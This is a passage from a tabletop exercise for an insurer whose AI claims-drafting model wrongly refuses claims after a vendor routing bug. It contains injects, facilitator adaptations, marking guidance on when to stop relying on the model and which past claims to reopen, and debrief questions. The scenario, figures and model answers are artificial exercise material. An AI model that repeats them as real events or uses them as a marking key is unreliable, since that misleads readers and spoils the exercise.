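| 7 | 1:30 | 9 September | Vendor's status notice | IT manager | "A bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of requests from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. We have resolved it." | Anthropic: a notice of 9 September with the same dates and no rate | Asks for the rate and whether the notice covers the cloud route; starts the review of past claims at 5 August |
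| 8 | 1:38 | 9 September | Email from the finance director | Head of claims | "The vendor has fixed it and complaints are back to three a week. The extra checks cost us nearly 100 hours a day. Can they stop today?" | Anthropic: six good days came before the relapse. Assumption: the cost | Reduces the checks instead of ending them; sets a figure at which full checking resumes |
| 9 | 1:46 | 9 September | Call from a customer | Compliance officer | "You refused my son's operation on 20 August for missing papers, so I put it on my credit card. I didn't appeal. I assumed you were right." | KFF: customers appealed fewer than 1% of refusals | Reopens claims whether or not anyone complained; puts people in hardship first |
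| 10 | 2:00 | 12 September | Vendor's status notice | IT manager | "We have dealt with every cause of the recent quality problems and see nothing further wrong." | Anthropic: a similar notice of 12 September 2025 | Compares the notice with this week's drafts |
| 11 | 2:10 | 12 September | Email from a team leader | Head of claims | "Missing papers again, since Wednesday. Different people this time." | Anthropic: a new change caused a relapse. Assumption: the date and symptom | Restores full checks or changes route; adds the days since 10 September to the review |
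| 12 | 2:22 | 18 September | Email from the cloud company | IT manager | "The vendor's routing repair is now complete on our service. It may have affected a very small number of requests since 12 August." | Anthropic: the last rollout finished by 18 September | Adds the hospital team's claims to the review; corrects any statement that its drafts were unaffected |

The facilitator should adapt the list to what the players do. The Department of Homeland Security describes a related type of exercise, the game, in which staff can script the consequences of players' decisions in advance or work them out during play. This tabletop uses the second method in three places. If the players have added no checks by round 3, the finance director doesn't write. If they have moved all their work to the cloud route and left it there, the relapse doesn't affect them, so the facilitator skips inject 11 and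 spends the time on past claims. The facilitator also skips inject 11 if the players find the relapse in the round 4 folder before 2:10.

### When to stop relying on the model

The right answer in round 1 depends on the version, so the evaluator's marking sheet needs both answers. In the obvious version, forty wrong refusals a day is four times the limit in the plan, so examiners shouldn't keep approving refusals as they do now. In the subtle version, four a day is within the limit, so the insurer can reasonably carry on while it investigates.

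A strong team in round 1 admits that it doesn't know the rate and takes a modest precaution. For example, a second examiner could open the file whenever the model proposes a refusal. At 0.8% in the obvious version, that means about 980 files a day, or 98 hours of work if each takes six minutes (an assumption, with a range of four to eight). The department can manage this because it has more than 800 working hours a day. The team also samples some approvals, since it can't yet know that the fault only produces refusals.

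A weak team reads 20 good drafts and declares the model sound. At a fault rate of 0.8%, 20 random drafts have an 85% chance of showing nothing wrong, even in the obvious version. A weak team might also move Dana to a new session, which would probably end her complaint and remove the team's best clue.

If the rate is near 16%, both versions are over the limit by round 2, with 800 or 80 wrong refusals a day. The players have no word from the vendor and may have only one bad draft in the folder. A strong response acts on the chart, the folder and the hospital's call together. The players might approve refusals for missing papers only after someone has opened the file, or they might move the work to the cloud route. Moving everything would put 5,500 requests a day on that route. At its peak error rate of 0.18%, just under ten of those would go wrong, which is barely within the limit.

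Turning the model off completely is safe, but the department would fall behind by about 2,150 to 3,300 claims each day if an examiner can decide 15 to 25 claims a day unaided (another assumption). The evaluator should accept this choice from a team that has worked out the backlog and planned for it. Waiting for the vendor to confirm a fault is the weak response, and in this scenario it delays action by a week.

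In Round 3, the players are tempted to stop checking because the vendor has announced a repair, complaints have fallen and the folder is clean. A strong team keeps a daily sample large enough to catch a relapse that would matter to it. Checking 186 drafts takes about 19 hours and would probably reveal a return to 16% within a day, even in the subtle version. A milder relapse could take several days to show. The team also writes down the figure that would make it resume full checks and names the person who will count. A weak team stops checking because of the vendor's notice and learns of the relapse from inject 11, two days after it began.

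### Which past claims to reopen

If nobody adds checks, the direct route misroutes 960 requests in the first 24 days, 240 to 4,800 in the next six days, and 800 to 3,200 during the four-day relapse. That makes 2,000 to about 9,000 wrong refusals in the obvious version and a tenth as many in the subtle version. The cloud route adds at most about 33 misrouted requests.

Customer appeals would reveal few of these errors. KFF counted at least 262,982 appeals for about 85 million refused claims, or roughly 0.3%. At that rate, the 960 wrong refusals in the first 24 days would lead to about three appeals. Customers who know that their papers were in order may well appeal more often, but even at ten times the usual rate, more than 900 of the wrong refusals would go unappealed.

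ASIC advises firms to go back to the date when they reasonably suspect the failure first caused a loss, and to include everyone it may have affected without asking them to apply. Where records are missing, assumptions should favour the customer. In a strong response by these standards, the insurer reopens every refusal for missing papers on the direct route since 5 August, giving priority to people who have already paid a hospital. It also checks samples of other refusals and of approvals, in case the fault is wider. The compliance officer records why the insurer chose those dates.

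In the obvious version, there are between 10,000 and 17,000 administrative refusals over the 34 faulty days. Reopening them at six minutes each would take 1,000 to 1,700 hours, or about two days' work for the whole department. In the subtle version there are 8,300 to 8,900, and at least nine in ten of those refusals were correct. Somebody will probably object that this is a poor use of two days. One answer is to pay small claims without reopening them, since ASIC allows time-saving assumptions as long as customers don't lose by them.

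A weak response reopens only the claims that people complained about, or only those from 29 August onward, because complaints jumped then. Starting on 29 August leaves out 960 wrong refusals in the obvious version. This mistake is easy to make in round 2, when the players have no better date, but it is serious in round 3, when the vendor has given them 5 August.

The logs from inject 6 record which route and session produced each draft. If nobody stopped the deletion, the logs for 5 to 9 August are gone by round 3, and the team can't sort about 27,500 drafts by route. A strong team then treats all the claims behind those drafts as if they came from the direct route, while a weak team leaves them out because it can't prove anything was wrong with them.

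Players have to expand the review in round 4, when the relapse adds new dates and the cloud company's email adds a second group of customers. Some will resist reopening a decision they have just made. A team that reported its first list as provisional will find reopening it much easier than one that has told the board the matter is closed.

### Debrief questions

During play, the evaluator notes who made each decision, what it was, what prompted it, how the group reached it and what came of it. These five items come from CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), which also tells evaluators not to prompt players. For this exercise, the evaluator also records how many drafts the players had read when they made each decision.

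CISA suggests opening the discussion with whether the players met the objectives, what went well, what gaps appeared and what should happen next. The facilitator then reveals the ground truth and asks:

1. In which round did you first have enough evidence to stop relying on the drafts, and in which round did you act?
2. When a folder contained no errors, what did you conclude? How many drafts would you have needed to be reasonably sure?
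3. Who first asked how the two teams reached the model? Could anyone here answer that question about our own systems today?
4. How long did you blame the new claim form, and what changed your mind?
5. Which of your decisions would have been different if the vendor had posted nothing at all?
6. Did anyone stop the deletion of the logs? Who has the authority to do that here, and how quickly could they do it?
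7. When you first chose a start date for reopening claims, which customers did it leave out?
8. What figure would make you stop using the model next time, and who would be counting?
9. This scenario had one cause. If there had been two, which evidence would you have thrown away?
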